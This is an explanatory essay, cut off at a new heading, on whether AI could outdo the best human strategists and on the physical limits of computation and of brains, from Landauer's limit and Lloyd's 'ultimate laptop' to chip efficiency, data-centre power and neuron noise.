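# Could artificial intelligence surpass the best human strategists, and do physical limits bound it?

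## The claim and the comparison with vehicles

Strategy is choosing actions over time to reach a goal when other agents, with goals of their own, respond. Generals, party leaders, heads of companies in competitive markets, and chess and poker players all do it. Someone digging a well alone may plan carefully, but that is not strategy in this sense because no other agent responds. Strategic reasoning means judging a situation, predicting what others will do, and making and revising plans. It does not include the soldiers, money, votes and machinery that carry out a plan, though in a real victory it is hard to separate the effects of reasoning from those of resources.

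Computers have played chess better than any human since about 2000, and Go since the 2010s. People disagree about whether machines could also surpass the best human strategists in war, politics and business, and about what, if anything, would stop them from improving further. People often answer both questions by comparing intelligence with vehicles.

### The argument in steps

Written out, it runs like this:

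1. Air resistance, heat and the strength of materials limit how fast a vehicle can go.
2. Thinking is the processing of information, and no comparable limit stands in its way.
3. So engineers can go on improving machine intelligence without end.
4. Strategy is a use of intelligence, so a more intelligent reasoner is a better strategist.
5. The best human strategists have some fixed, finite level of ability.
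6. Therefore machines can outdo the strongest human strategists, and by any margin.

The conclusion does not depend on step 1, which only supplies a contrast that makes step 2 look plausible. Step 3 follows from step 2 only if physics is the only thing that could halt improvement. Missing information, too little time to search through the options, and unpredictable opponents may also limit a strategist. Step 4 assumes that success in strategy comes mostly from thinking.

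The six steps above contrast intelligence with vehicles, but another version of the argument uses a vehicle as an example of what intelligence might be like. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski, a critic of the whole line of thought, laid this version out in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk he published on his site Idle Words. Someone who saw a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought that nothing could go faster. A motorcycle can, but evolution had no direct path to the motorcycle and had to produce people first. Minds far smarter than ours might likewise be possible even if evolution could not reach them. Cegłowski grants that intelligence probably has some natural limit but adds that nobody knows where it is, so the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart.

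The cheetah example supports only one of the six premises he lists, the one about the range of possible minds. The others are that thinking minds exist, that they run on ordinary physics, that computers can still get smaller and faster, that an artificial mind would work at electronic speed, and that it would want to improve itself.

Some of his own objections concern the link between intelligence and getting one's way. He points out that Stephen Hawking could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats. In the 1930s, Australian troops with machine guns mounted on trucks set out to cull emus, and the birds scattered and escaped. These cases are evidence against the idea that a large enough intellect can secure any outcome it wants. They are weaker evidence against the narrower idea that the better reasoner tends to win when two sides have similar means,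 which is what a claim about strategists depends on.

### What stops a vehicle

For a car or an aircraft moving through air, the power needed to overcome drag is

P = ½ρC_dAv³

where ρ is the density of the air, C_d a number that depends on the vehicle's shape, A its frontal area and v its speed. The cube has a simple origin. A faster vehicle meets more air each second and also pushes that air aside harder, so the drag force grows with the square of the speed. Power is force multiplied by speed, which brings in v once more. Twice the speed therefore takes eight times the power, and ten times the speed a thousand times.

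A car with a drag coefficient of 0.3 and a frontal area of 2.2 square metres needs about 8.5 kilowatts to push through the air at 100 km/h, about 68 kilowatts at 200 km/h, and about 8,500 kilowatts at 1,000 km/h. The last figure is too low because drag coefficients rise near the speed of sound.

This formula gives the power needed at each speed, but it doesn't set a top speed. A vehicle can go faster until its engine can't supply any more power, unless its tyres or skin fail first. The absolute limit is the speed of light, which is far higher, because the energy needed to accelerate any object with mass grows without bound as the object approaches that speed.

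| Runner or vehicle | Speed |
|---|---|
| Usain Bolt, average over his 100 m world record (2009) | 37.6 km/h |
| Cheetah, sprinting | about 100 km/h |
| Peregrine falcon, diving | over 300 km/h |
| Ack Attack, a streamlined record motorcycle (2010) | 606 km/h |
| ThrustSSC, a jet-powered car (1997) | 1,228 km/h |
| SR-71, a reconnaissance aircraft (1976) | 3,530 km/h |
| Apollo 10, returning from the Moon (1969) | about 39,900 km/h |
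| Light in a vacuum | about 1,080,000,000 km/h |

Every machine in the table has a top speed, and every one is faster than any animal. The jet car went about twelve times as fast as the cheetah, though both faced air resistance. Whether a limit exists and where it lies are therefore separate questions, and answering one doesn't answer the other. Contrary to step 2 of the argument, thought does have physical limits, as the physics of computation shows. Machines might still surpass human strategists by as much as the jet car surpassed the cheetah, or they might not. The effect of air resistance on vehicles doesn't show where the limit on strategy is.

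The table also shows engineers getting past apparent speed limits by changing the design or the medium. The SR-71 flew so high that ρ in the formula was a small fraction of its value at sea level, and Apollo 10 reached its top speed where there was hardly any air. In each case, the earlier limit applied to only one way of going fast. Light is still about 27,000 times faster than Apollo 10.

### Is the best human near the limit?

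Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), written after he worked on AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress, contains an argument from running that the most persuasive humans are unlikely to have reached the limit of persuasion. Alexander puts Usain Bolt alone at the far end of a bell curve, about six standard deviations above the average, a level that roughly one person in a billion would reach if the curve held that far out. If the laws of nature forbade speeds above 15 miles an hour, many athletes would reach 15 and nobody would stand out. Bolt's lead therefore suggests that the size of the population, rather than a physical law, determines how good the best person is. The physical limit, the speed of light, is ten million times higher by Alexander's figure, and nearly twenty-nine million times Bolt's average speed in his record race. Alexander concludes that it would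 be an odd coincidence if the most charismatic politician alive were exactly at the limit of charisma.

The test is a good one where it applies. Any attentive adult can reach the ceiling in noughts and crosses, so the game has no champions. But the absence of crowding shows only that there is some room above the best person, not how much. The comparison between Bolt's speed and the speed of light applies to persuasion or generalship only if those skills, like speed, have an enormous range, which is the point in dispute. The test also requires a way to measure the skill. Runners can be timed, but nobody has measured statesmen in a way that would show whether the best of them bunch together.

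In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his site The Technium, technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the comparison with physical quantities to argue the opposite. He argues that temperature, space, time and speed are all finite, so reason is probably finite too, and he asks what evidence we have that its limit is not at or just above the human level. Cosmologists do not know whether space is finite, so that example is weak. The larger problem is that speed, his best example, has a limit vastly higher than anything can run, so the finiteness of reason would not suggest that its limit is close to human ability. Kelly's question about evidence is still fair, and comparing brains with what physics permits is one way to look for an answer.

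His further point about machines is harder to dismiss. Machines as a class beat people at running, lifting and precise cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He expects the same of artificial minds, partly because he doubts that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. A strategist needs many abilities at once, so a collection of machines that each excel at one of them would not necessarily amount to a superhuman strategist.

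### Three claims that the argument runs together

A ceiling is a level of performance that no improvement of the reasoner can exceed, in a stated task and under stated conditions. Headroom is the distance between the best human performance and that ceiling. With these two words the argument comes apart into three claims:

- **The no-ceiling claim:** machine intelligence can improve without limit.
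- **The headroom claim:** a ceiling exists, and it lies far above the best humans.
- **The strategy claim:** machines can become better than the best humans at strategy in particular.

Kelly attributes the no-ceiling claim to believers in superhuman AI, but prominent people on that side do not seem to need it. In *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), an episode of Google DeepMind's podcast, Legg, a co-founder of the company, asked whether human intelligence is the upper limit of what is possible and answered "absolutely not". His answer implies that there is room above human intelligence, but not that the room is unlimited. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, accept that physical limits exist. They write in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, that brains are far from those limits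 and that machines could get near them.

The strategy claim is logically independent of the other two. It could be true even if there is little headroom, since a machine that was only slightly but reliably better than the best general would satisfy it. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a similar idea when they say that groups with fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning have repeatedly come to dominate others, and give the Spanish conquistadors as an example. The claim could also be false even if there is enormous headroom in intelligence generally. The outcomes of wars and elections may depend so much on chance and on facts nobody can obtain that better thinking changes little. Or nobody might find out how to build a machine that uses the headroom.

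The claim that ability has no ceiling depends partly on how ability is measured. "Twice as smart" has no plain meaning, unlike "twice as fast", because intelligence lacks the natural scale that speed has. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, illustrates the problem with a system that gets a certain kind of task right 99 per cent of the time, and so fails about once in 100 tasks. At 99.9 per cent it fails about once in 1,000, and as its reliability approaches 100 per cent, the number of tasks between failures goes to infinity. The same improvement therefore approaches a ceiling when measured by success rate, but has no ceiling when measured by the number of tasks between failures.

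Chess ratings are logarithms of players' underlying strengths, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A steady rise in rating points is therefore an exponential rise in the odds. A claim that ability has no ceiling means little unless the measure is specified. The natural measures for a strategist are bounded, because a side cannot win more than all of its contests.

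Rapid progress does not settle the matter either. Ord points out that exponential growth often turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve. Such a curve looks unbounded until fairly late. In the standard model, ability grows at the rate kA − kA²/K, where A is the level of ability, k the rate of growth and K the ceiling. While A is one per cent of K, growth is only one per cent slower than a pure exponential, a difference too small for any real measurement of AI progress to detect.

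### What would count as a superhuman strategist

The oldest and most demanding definition in this literature comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Ord quotes. In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that such a machine could design better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Strategy is also an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would by definition be a superhuman strategist. But the definition is not evidence that such a machine can exist, and it requires far more than superhuman strategy. Legg has tried several times to define superintelligence and says that each attempt had a significant problem.

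In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom broke the idea into separate "superpowers". One of these, "strategizing", covers planning, forecasting, setting priorities and analysing to improve the chances of reaching a distant goal, including against intelligent opposition. Others include persuading people and breaking into computers. This division lets us consider strategy separately from other abilities, and "strategizing" is close to strategic reasoning as defined above.

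*Not all capabilities will be created equal* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a broader proposal. It recommends watching for "strategically superhuman" AI agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The essay lists three ingredients of strategic capacity today: predicting the world, especially people; social skills such as persuasion, delegation and building coalitions; and planning and gathering resources over years while adjusting to events. Its human examples are world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen. A machine could be unable to solve a Rubik's cube with its own hands and still qualify, since it could pay or persuade somebody to do it. This partly answers Kelly's point that no machine does everything.

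The agent must also have the means to act. In the discussion under the essay, a reader imagined a small agent running on a laptop with little money. The reply was that such an agent, however well it reasons, is not strategically superhuman until it has resources to rival the most capable human groups. The reader remained doubtful, because even the best human groups may not be very powerful without large resources, and a machine with better strategy and ten billion dollars could obviously do damage. The definition suits the essay's purpose of saying when humanity would lose control of its future. It is awkward for testing whether machines reason better, because a rich agent with ordinary judgement might meet it when a brilliant agent without money does not.

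The word "superhuman" also needs a stated opponent. According to notes for the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, which worked through Bostrom's book, a microscope might count as superhuman if the test is whether a company would pay more for it than for a person. For strategy, the usual opponents are the best individual, the best team, and people assisted by AI systems.

Comparing a machine with one person gives the machine credit for things that organisations already do, such as holding more information than one person can and working through the night. A general staff or a campaign office divides up the work, checks its members' errors and draws on past experience, so a machine might beat any single member and still lose to the whole organisation. However, a team can also do worse than its best member.

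People with AI assistance are an unusual benchmark because they can improve as AI does. A commenter on the 2025 essay pointed out that if better AI also makes people better strategists, machines might never surpass them, however powerful the machines become. A team that has the same machine it is competing against can always copy the machine's recommendations, so the machine acting alone can come out ahead only where the people slow it down, overrule it wrongly or cannot act on its advice. The essay's author accepted that the benchmark moves but thought this gave limited protection, since AI systems could adopt many of the same aids, with exceptions such as brain implants. Most of the disagreement is about which question is being asked. Testing whether machine reasoning exceeds human reasoning calls for a comparison with people without AI, while the question of who ends up in control calls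 for a comparison with people using whatever they will really have.

### Kinds of ceiling

Ord's paper is about AI systems that help build better AI systems, and where that process would stop. He lists six kinds of ceiling, roughly from the most fundamental to the most local.

The highest limits are those of intelligence itself. Even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to learn facts it could not deduce, could lose a game in which its opponent started with too great an advantage, and might be unable to predict some behavior of chaotic systems or other agents. These limits matter more to strategy than the physics of computers does, because they would apply even to a strategist with unlimited computing power.

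Ord puts the limits of intelligence per unit of resource below them. Even with perfect hardware and algorithms, a mind might be smarter if it had more matter and energy. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow.

The next two kinds of limit apply to particular technologies. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network (the type of program behind nearly all current AI) may fall far short of the best use of a given amount of computation. In the table of speeds, these correspond to the limits on cars, which aircraft escaped, and the limits on aircraft, which spacecraft escaped by leaving the atmosphere. No one knows whether anyone will find a similar way past the limits on chips and neural networks.

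Data can also limit progress. Ord mentions that training data, including any data an AI system could collect while improving itself, lack much of the information in many domains, especially context and knowledge that people cannot put into words. Strategy seems vulnerable to this limit because much of what an experienced negotiator or commander knows has never been written down, and archives contain far more about what leaders decided than about what would have happened had they decided otherwise. Finally, progress may stall before reaching any of these limits because of shortcomings in the AI system that began the process.

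Ord complains that discussions of self-improving AI tend to assume that it will keep improving until it reaches the limits of intelligence itself, and then treat the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational. But improvement stops at the first limit it reaches, which may be well below the others. A shortage of data, for example, could keep a machine below the level of the best human strategists even if physics allowed something far better.

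## What physics allows a computer to do

The laws of energy, heat and light limit what any computer can do. Some of these limits apply to anything that processes information, whether a chip or a brain, and are extremely far from being reached. The limits on the chips that engineers know how to make, and on the electricity to run them, are much closer.

### The heat released by erasing a bit

A bit is a choice between two values, 0 and 1. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit must release heat of at least

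E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins, and ln 2 about 0.69. At a room temperature of 300 kelvins this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A box containing a single gas molecule shows where the formula comes from. The molecule represents 0 when it is in the left half and 1 when it is in the right half. Erasing the bit means getting the molecule into the left half wherever it started, which a piston can do by slowly halving the volume from the right. The molecule exerts a pressure of kT/V on the piston, where V is the remaining volume, so the total work over the stroke is kT ln 2. The temperature has not changed, so the molecule has the same energy as before, and all of that work has left the box as heat.

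The result does not depend on pistons. In his 2000 paper *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd explains that the laws of motion never merge two different states of the world into one, so some trace of the old value has to survive. That trace is either in another part of the computer's memory or in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

Only operations that lose information have to dissipate this energy. A NOT operation turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can always be recovered from its output, and in principle it need not dissipate any energy. An AND operation returns 0 for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, so the inputs can't be recovered from a 0. In the 1950s John von Neumann wrongly guessed that every logical operation must dissipate kT ln 2. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be carried out using only reversible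 steps. Landauer's formula therefore sets a minimum energy for erasing information but doesn't directly limit the amount of computing. In practice this energy loss is hard to avoid, because real machines make errors, and a machine that corrects an error must then erase the record of it.

Chilling the computer lowers T, but a refrigerator then has to pump the heat into the warmer room. Even a perfect refrigerator uses exactly as much energy as the chilling saves.

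### Speed and memory

To compute, a machine has to pass from one physical state to another that a measurement could tell apart from the first. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that this takes a time of at least

t = πħ/2E

where E is the average energy of the system above its lowest possible energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

The simplest case is flipping one quantum bit. Its two values are both equal mixtures of a state with no energy and a state with energy 2E, so the average energy is E. In one value the two parts of the mixture are in step, like two waves whose crests coincide, and in the other they are exactly out of step. The high-energy part oscillates faster, so the phase difference between the parts grows by 2E/ħ radians a second. The bit has flipped when the difference has grown by half a turn, or π radians, and dividing π by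 2E/ħ gives the formula.

A machine with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, or about 6 × 10³³ per joule. The machine can use this energy again for the next operation, whereas the energy in Landauer's limit leaves as heat. Adding processors without adding energy doesn't raise the total. If a thousand processors share the same energy equally, each runs at a thousandth of the speed.

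Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit in the 1960s. He divided the total energy of a mass m, from Einstein's E = mc², by Planck's constant h and got about 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram. Lloyd notes that critics faulted Bremermann for misreading the uncertainty principle, the rule of quantum mechanics that connects energy with time. The Margolus-Levitin theorem has a firmer basis and gives a figure exactly four times as high.

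Memory has a limit too. Jacob Bekenstein argued in 1981 that a sphere of radius R with energy E inside it can hold no more than

I = 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light. He got there by thinking about black holes. Physicists assign every black hole an entropy, a measure of the information hidden inside it, in proportion to its surface area. If a small, light object could hold unlimited information, someone could drop it into a black hole, and the hole would grow too little to account for what had vanished. Total entropy would fall, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. For one kilogram in a sphere of one litre, the bound comes to about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

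### One kilogram of matter

Lloyd applied these results to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its energy is mc², about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so it could perform about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. To estimate its memory, he calculated how much information the radiation in a litre could carry at that energy, and got about 2 × 10³¹ bits. He used this figure instead of Bekenstein's bound, which is much higher here.

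To use all its energy for computation, Lloyd's machine would have to turn all its matter into radiation at nearly 600 million kelvins, a state he compares to a thermonuclear explosion. It would also have to correct errors, and its surface could carry away the resulting waste only if fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong. Even then, the machine would have to take in and give off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun radiates.

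Squeezing the kilogram makes signals inside it arrive sooner but leaves less room for memory. Squeezed far enough, it becomes a black hole that could hold about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits and would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after at most 10³² operations. Physicists can't determine whether a black hole could compute at all without a theory of quantum gravity, which they do not have. A later paper, *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, argues that the one-litre machine's limits are also lower, by a factor of a thousand when it runs operations in parallel and a billion when it must run them one after another.

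A more useful figure is for a computer that does not convert its matter into energy. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of matter could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second if each atomic nucleus stored one bit and the ordinary electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons did the processing. Getting data in and out would still be slow, since reading a memory of 10²³ bits through a single channel at a trillion bits a second would take thousands of years.

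These results refute the no-ceiling claim for a machine of any given size. Such a machine can hold only a finite number of bits, so only a finite number of different programs can fit in it. On any task that can be scored, at least one of those programs scores at least as high as every other, and its score is the machine's ceiling. A bigger machine may have a higher ceiling, but size is limited too, because a contest lasts a limited time and matter can't arrive from further away than light travels in that time. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, applied the same limits to the universe as a whole and still got finite numbers.

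Toby Walsh listed physical limits among his reasons for doubting runaway growth in machine intelligence. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) accepted that such limits exist but replied that they may be too far off for anyone to reach in practice. This seems right for the limits described so far. Yampolskiy also suggested that physical constants might change faster than machines improve, but he gave no measurements to support this.

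### Distance

The speed of light also limits how quickly the parts of a large machine can exchange information. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, point out that at the clock rate of an Nvidia H100, a processor common in AI data centres, light travels only 16 centimetres per tick. It needs more than 6,000 ticks to cross a site one kilometre wide. In Lloyd's ultimate laptop, a signal takes about ten billion times as long to cross the machine as a bit takes to flip, so the machine could work only as an enormous number of nearly separate parts.

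Light is still very fast compared with the signals in a brain. The fastest human nerve signals travel at roughly 100 metres a second, so they cross 10 centimetres in a millisecond. Light travels 300 kilometres in the same time. A machine as wide as a small country could therefore pass a signal across itself as quickly as a brain can, if the signal travelled in a straight line at full speed. Signals in glass fibre travel about a third slower, and switches add further delay.

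A computer the size of the Earth would take some forty times as long as a brain to pass a signal across its full width, because light needs about 42 milliseconds to cover the Earth's diameter. Like an army, it would have to either wait for a central decision or let its local parts decide on their own. The delay would hardly matter in a campaign that takes months to plan, but it might in missile defence.

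### What a brain's power would buy

A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. At Landauer's limit of 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, that much power could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits each second.

Readers may want to compare that number with estimates of how much computing the brain does. The best known come from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts. He finds it plausible that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation.

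The range comes mostly from counting signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and each receives 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. The low end of the range allows one FLOP per signal, and the high end allows 100 to cover more complicated synapses and learning, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith separately estimated the computation needed to work out when each of the brain's roughly 10¹¹ nerve cells fires, and arrived at the same range.

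These figures could be too low or too high. A model that updated every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a signal had arrived, would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP per second before any complications. But counting parts can also give far too high a figure, as Carlsmith shows with Nvidia's V100 chip, which has about 20 billion transistors and a billion clock ticks a second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per tick would give 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, but the chip actually performs about 10¹⁴, which is 200,000 times less. Overall, he judges that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is below 10 per cent. He stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus and that he is not a neuroscientist himself.

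The 7 × 10²¹ erasures are at least 70,000 times Carlsmith's range, but that ratio doesn't measure how far the brain falls short of the physical limit, because erasures and FLOP are different units with no fixed conversion rate. An ordinary chip carries out a single FLOP through many small logical steps, many of which erase information. Ho and colleagues estimate that even a very efficient circuit for multiplying two four-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in each multiplication. Multiplying more precise numbers takes many more. A reversible computer could in principle complete the same FLOP while erasing almost nothing. Besides, Carlsmith's numbers describe a computer that could match the brain, and the brain itself may not do anything that resembles a FLOP.

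### How much better chips can get

Ord's list of ceilings included the limits of the hardware that engineers currently use, and for chips there is a serious attempt to find the number. Nearly all processors use a technology called CMOS, in which transistors switch by gaining and losing electric charge and give up almost all of that energy as heat. Ho and colleagues modelled the energy that each FLOP needs as

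E = QN + CLNV²

The first term covers the transistors, where Q is the heat from one switch and N is the number of switches. The second covers the wires between the transistors, where C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L is the average wire length and V is the voltage.

None of these quantities can shrink indefinitely. A switch that used only Landauer's minimum would flip at random from thermal motion, and reliable switching takes ten to a hundred times as much energy. Lowering the voltage saves energy until transistors leak too much current or their on and off states can no longer be distinguished. Capacitance per metre of wire has barely changed since 2007. Wires are a growing part of the problem, because smaller transistors take less energy to switch while a single chip now contains kilometres of wire connecting them.

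The team then repeatedly drew random values from a plausible range for each quantity to see how much the results varied. Their central estimate is that CMOS chips can become about 200 times as efficient as the H100, which performs about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule on 16-bit numbers. The range within one standard deviation is wide, from about 40 to about 1,000 times. The efficiency of graphics processors such as the H100 had been doubling about every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 200-fold improvement would take about two decades.

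Even at that central limit, one 16-bit operation would release roughly a million times Landauer's minimum for a single bit, so physics leaves a great deal of room for improvement beyond CMOS. Ho and colleagues left out reversible circuits, optical connections and designs that process data inside the memory itself. Any of these might get past their limit, depending on whether the engineering problems can be solved.

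For CMOS itself, the estimate may be too optimistic, since the team counted only the wires inside the arithmetic units. In practice, moving data uses much of the energy. According to figures the team collected, a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while fetching one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes over 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic on it. Chips compensate by using each number many times before fetching the next, but not every kind of computation allows that.

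### Heat and electricity

An H100 can draw 700 watts through about eight square centimetres of silicon. If nearly all the heat comes off the silicon, that is more than 80 watts per square centimetre, around ten times what an electric hotplate gives off. Heat also limits how closely chips can be packed. Doubling a machine's width, depth and height at the same density multiplies its heat by eight but its outer surface by only four. Engineers therefore have to leave room for cooling, which puts the chips further apart and makes signals take longer to travel between them.

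The power supply limits the machine as a whole. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in its November update, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware. Amazon runs the site for the AI company Anthropic. That is as much power as about 52 million human brains use, and more than the city of San Diego uses on average. The figure is an estimate of the most the site can draw, and it may use less on any given day. Epoch AI expects such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

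Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) puts the same site's computing capacity at the equivalent of about 818,000 H100 chips, or roughly 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, as in Carlsmith's central estimate, the site has the computing capacity of about 800,000 brains but uses as much power as 52 million, which makes it some 60 times less efficient than brains. At the top of his range, 10¹⁷, the site would be over 6,000 times less efficient, and at the bottom, 10¹³, it would be slightly more efficient.

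| Machine | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Human brain, Carlsmith's plausible range | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| One H100 chip | 10¹⁵ FLOP |
| New Carlisle data centre, about one gigawatt | 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| One gigawatt of chips at the central CMOS limit of Ho and colleagues | 3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter, Lloyd | 10⁴⁰ elementary operations |
| One kilogram with all its energy at work, Lloyd | 5 × 10⁵⁰ elementary operations |

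The last two rows count steps much simpler than a FLOP, but even a generous conversion to FLOPs would leave their values more than ten orders of magnitude above the best CMOS chips, and nobody knows how to build hardware that performs in that range.

If computing capacity kept growing at its present rate, it would exhaust the electricity supply long before it reached the limits of physics. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The world generates roughly 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average. A site that started at one gigawatt and doubled its power every seven months would need all of it within seven years, and making its chips 200 times as efficient would delay that by only about four and a half years. According to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels*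 (2026), the largest proposals are for campuses of several gigawatts, whose developers intend to generate their own power.

Electricity also sets a minimum price for computation. Ho and colleagues calculated in 2023 that the electricity to run an H100 for five years cost about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price. Even if chips became almost free, that expense would remain unless efficiency improved or power became cheaper.

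### From computation to strategy

All of these limits apply to computation. Deriving a limit on strategists from any of them would require knowing how much strategic skill a given amount of computation yields, and physics provides no way to work that out.

Walsh also wrote, in the paper to which Yampolskiy was replying, that speed alone does not bring more intelligence. However fast a dog thinks, he argued, it seems unlikely to take up chess. Yampolskiy replied that nobody has run the experiment, and that a dog might learn to play decently given thousands of years. He added that an old Intel 286 processor cannot recognise live speech but could if it ran faster. The processor example works because speech-recognition software already exists, and the old chip lacks only the speed to run it. It isn't clear that anyone has a comparable program for the kind of strategy that wins wars and elections,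 so it isn't clear that speed is what machines lack.

In 2020, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which is above the top of Carlsmith's plausible range for matching the human brain, yet no one could make it do what a person does. Carlsmith had warned that the software might be very hard to create. With current methods, creating it also takes far more computation than running it. One image-recognition system in his report needed about ten billion FLOP to classify a picture and a billion times as many to train.

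Strategic skill depends on methods as well as computation, so a low limit on chips would not imply a low limit on strategy. The most efficient way to plan a campaign may need far less computation than a brain uses on it, just as a pocket calculator multiplies large numbers with a tiny fraction of a brain's machinery. If so, existing computers could be powerful enough to surpass the best human strategists, but they would still need better methods.

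Ord imagines an AI system with unlimited computation. He thinks it would solve many problems, but doubts that it would excel at every intellectual task, at least with present designs and training. Much recent progress has come from rewarding systems for correct answers to problems a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. Their performance may level off on tasks without such a check. Strategy outside games is mostly hard to check this way, because a war or a merger happens only once, its result may take years to arrive, and even then historians disagree about whether the plan was good.

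## Whether the human brain is near the limit

Physical limits are far above what the brain does, but that does not show that any mind could use the extra room. A common argument that one could is that human ability stopped where it did for reasons that have little to do with thinking. A baby's head must fit through the birth canal. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight but, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, uses 20 per cent of the calories the body burns at rest. Its cells are slow and noisy, and it has one lifetime to learn. Evolution also favours a better brain only while it adds more surviving children than are lost to the need for more food and to dangerous births, so it would have stopped at a brain that was good enough, even if a much better one was possible.

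Machines escape many of these restrictions. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, groups human limits into time, computation and communication. Someone who lives to eighty has about 700,000 hours to learn everything, including the hours spent asleep. The language model GPT-3 learned from over 400 billion words and pieces of words, which Griffiths estimates is more than 5,000 years of continuous speech. A person's brain has a fixed capacity, but a company can buy more chips. People have to teach one another slowly, while a program's owner can copy everything it has learned to another machine. Yampolskiy adds that software can work without sleep and that programmers can edit it directly.

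Griffiths argues that the limits on human minds produced some human abilities, so he does not conclude that machines will have all of those abilities and more. People learn from a handful of examples because they have no time for thousands, and they break problems into smaller goals because they cannot plan all the way to the end. Computers have found a way to solve a Rubik's cube from any position in at most 20 moves, but the answers fill a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers use a method that takes about 50 moves and fits in a booklet. Learning from few examples matters a great deal to strategists because they have a limited number of wars to study, and more time and memory alone do not give a machine that skill.

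### Neuron size, noise, speed and energy

A neuron sends pulses along a fibre called an axon. Ion channels, protein valves in the cell's membrane, produce each pulse by letting charged atoms through. The channels are so small that heat alone can open or shut them. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that stiffer channels would be more reliable but take more energy to open.

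Neurons reduce the problem by using many channels at once, so that the random errors mostly cancel. But the noise falls only with the square root of the number of channels, so doubling the signal-to-noise ratio takes four times as many channels, as *Homeostatic regulation of neuronal function* points out, plus the energy to run them.

Noise also limits how thin an axon can be. Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that an axon becomes too noisy to work at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres, where one channel opening by accident can set off a false pulse. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false pulses a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. In the simulations in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, axons wider than 500 nanometres carried pulses reliably. An axon 500 nanometres wide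 is roughly three times as wide as the thinnest workable one and takes up about nine times the space.

Faster signals require even more space. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes pulses only about 40 per cent faster. At that rate, doubling the speed requires an axon four times as wide, which uses four times the energy and fills sixteen times the volume. Fatty insulation makes axons faster and reduces their energy use but adds bulk. According to research described in *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014), the energy supply probably limits axons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, to an average of about seven pulses a second. Chips run through billions of cycles a second, though the brain partly compensates by using billions of neurons at once.

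### Would a bigger brain be better?

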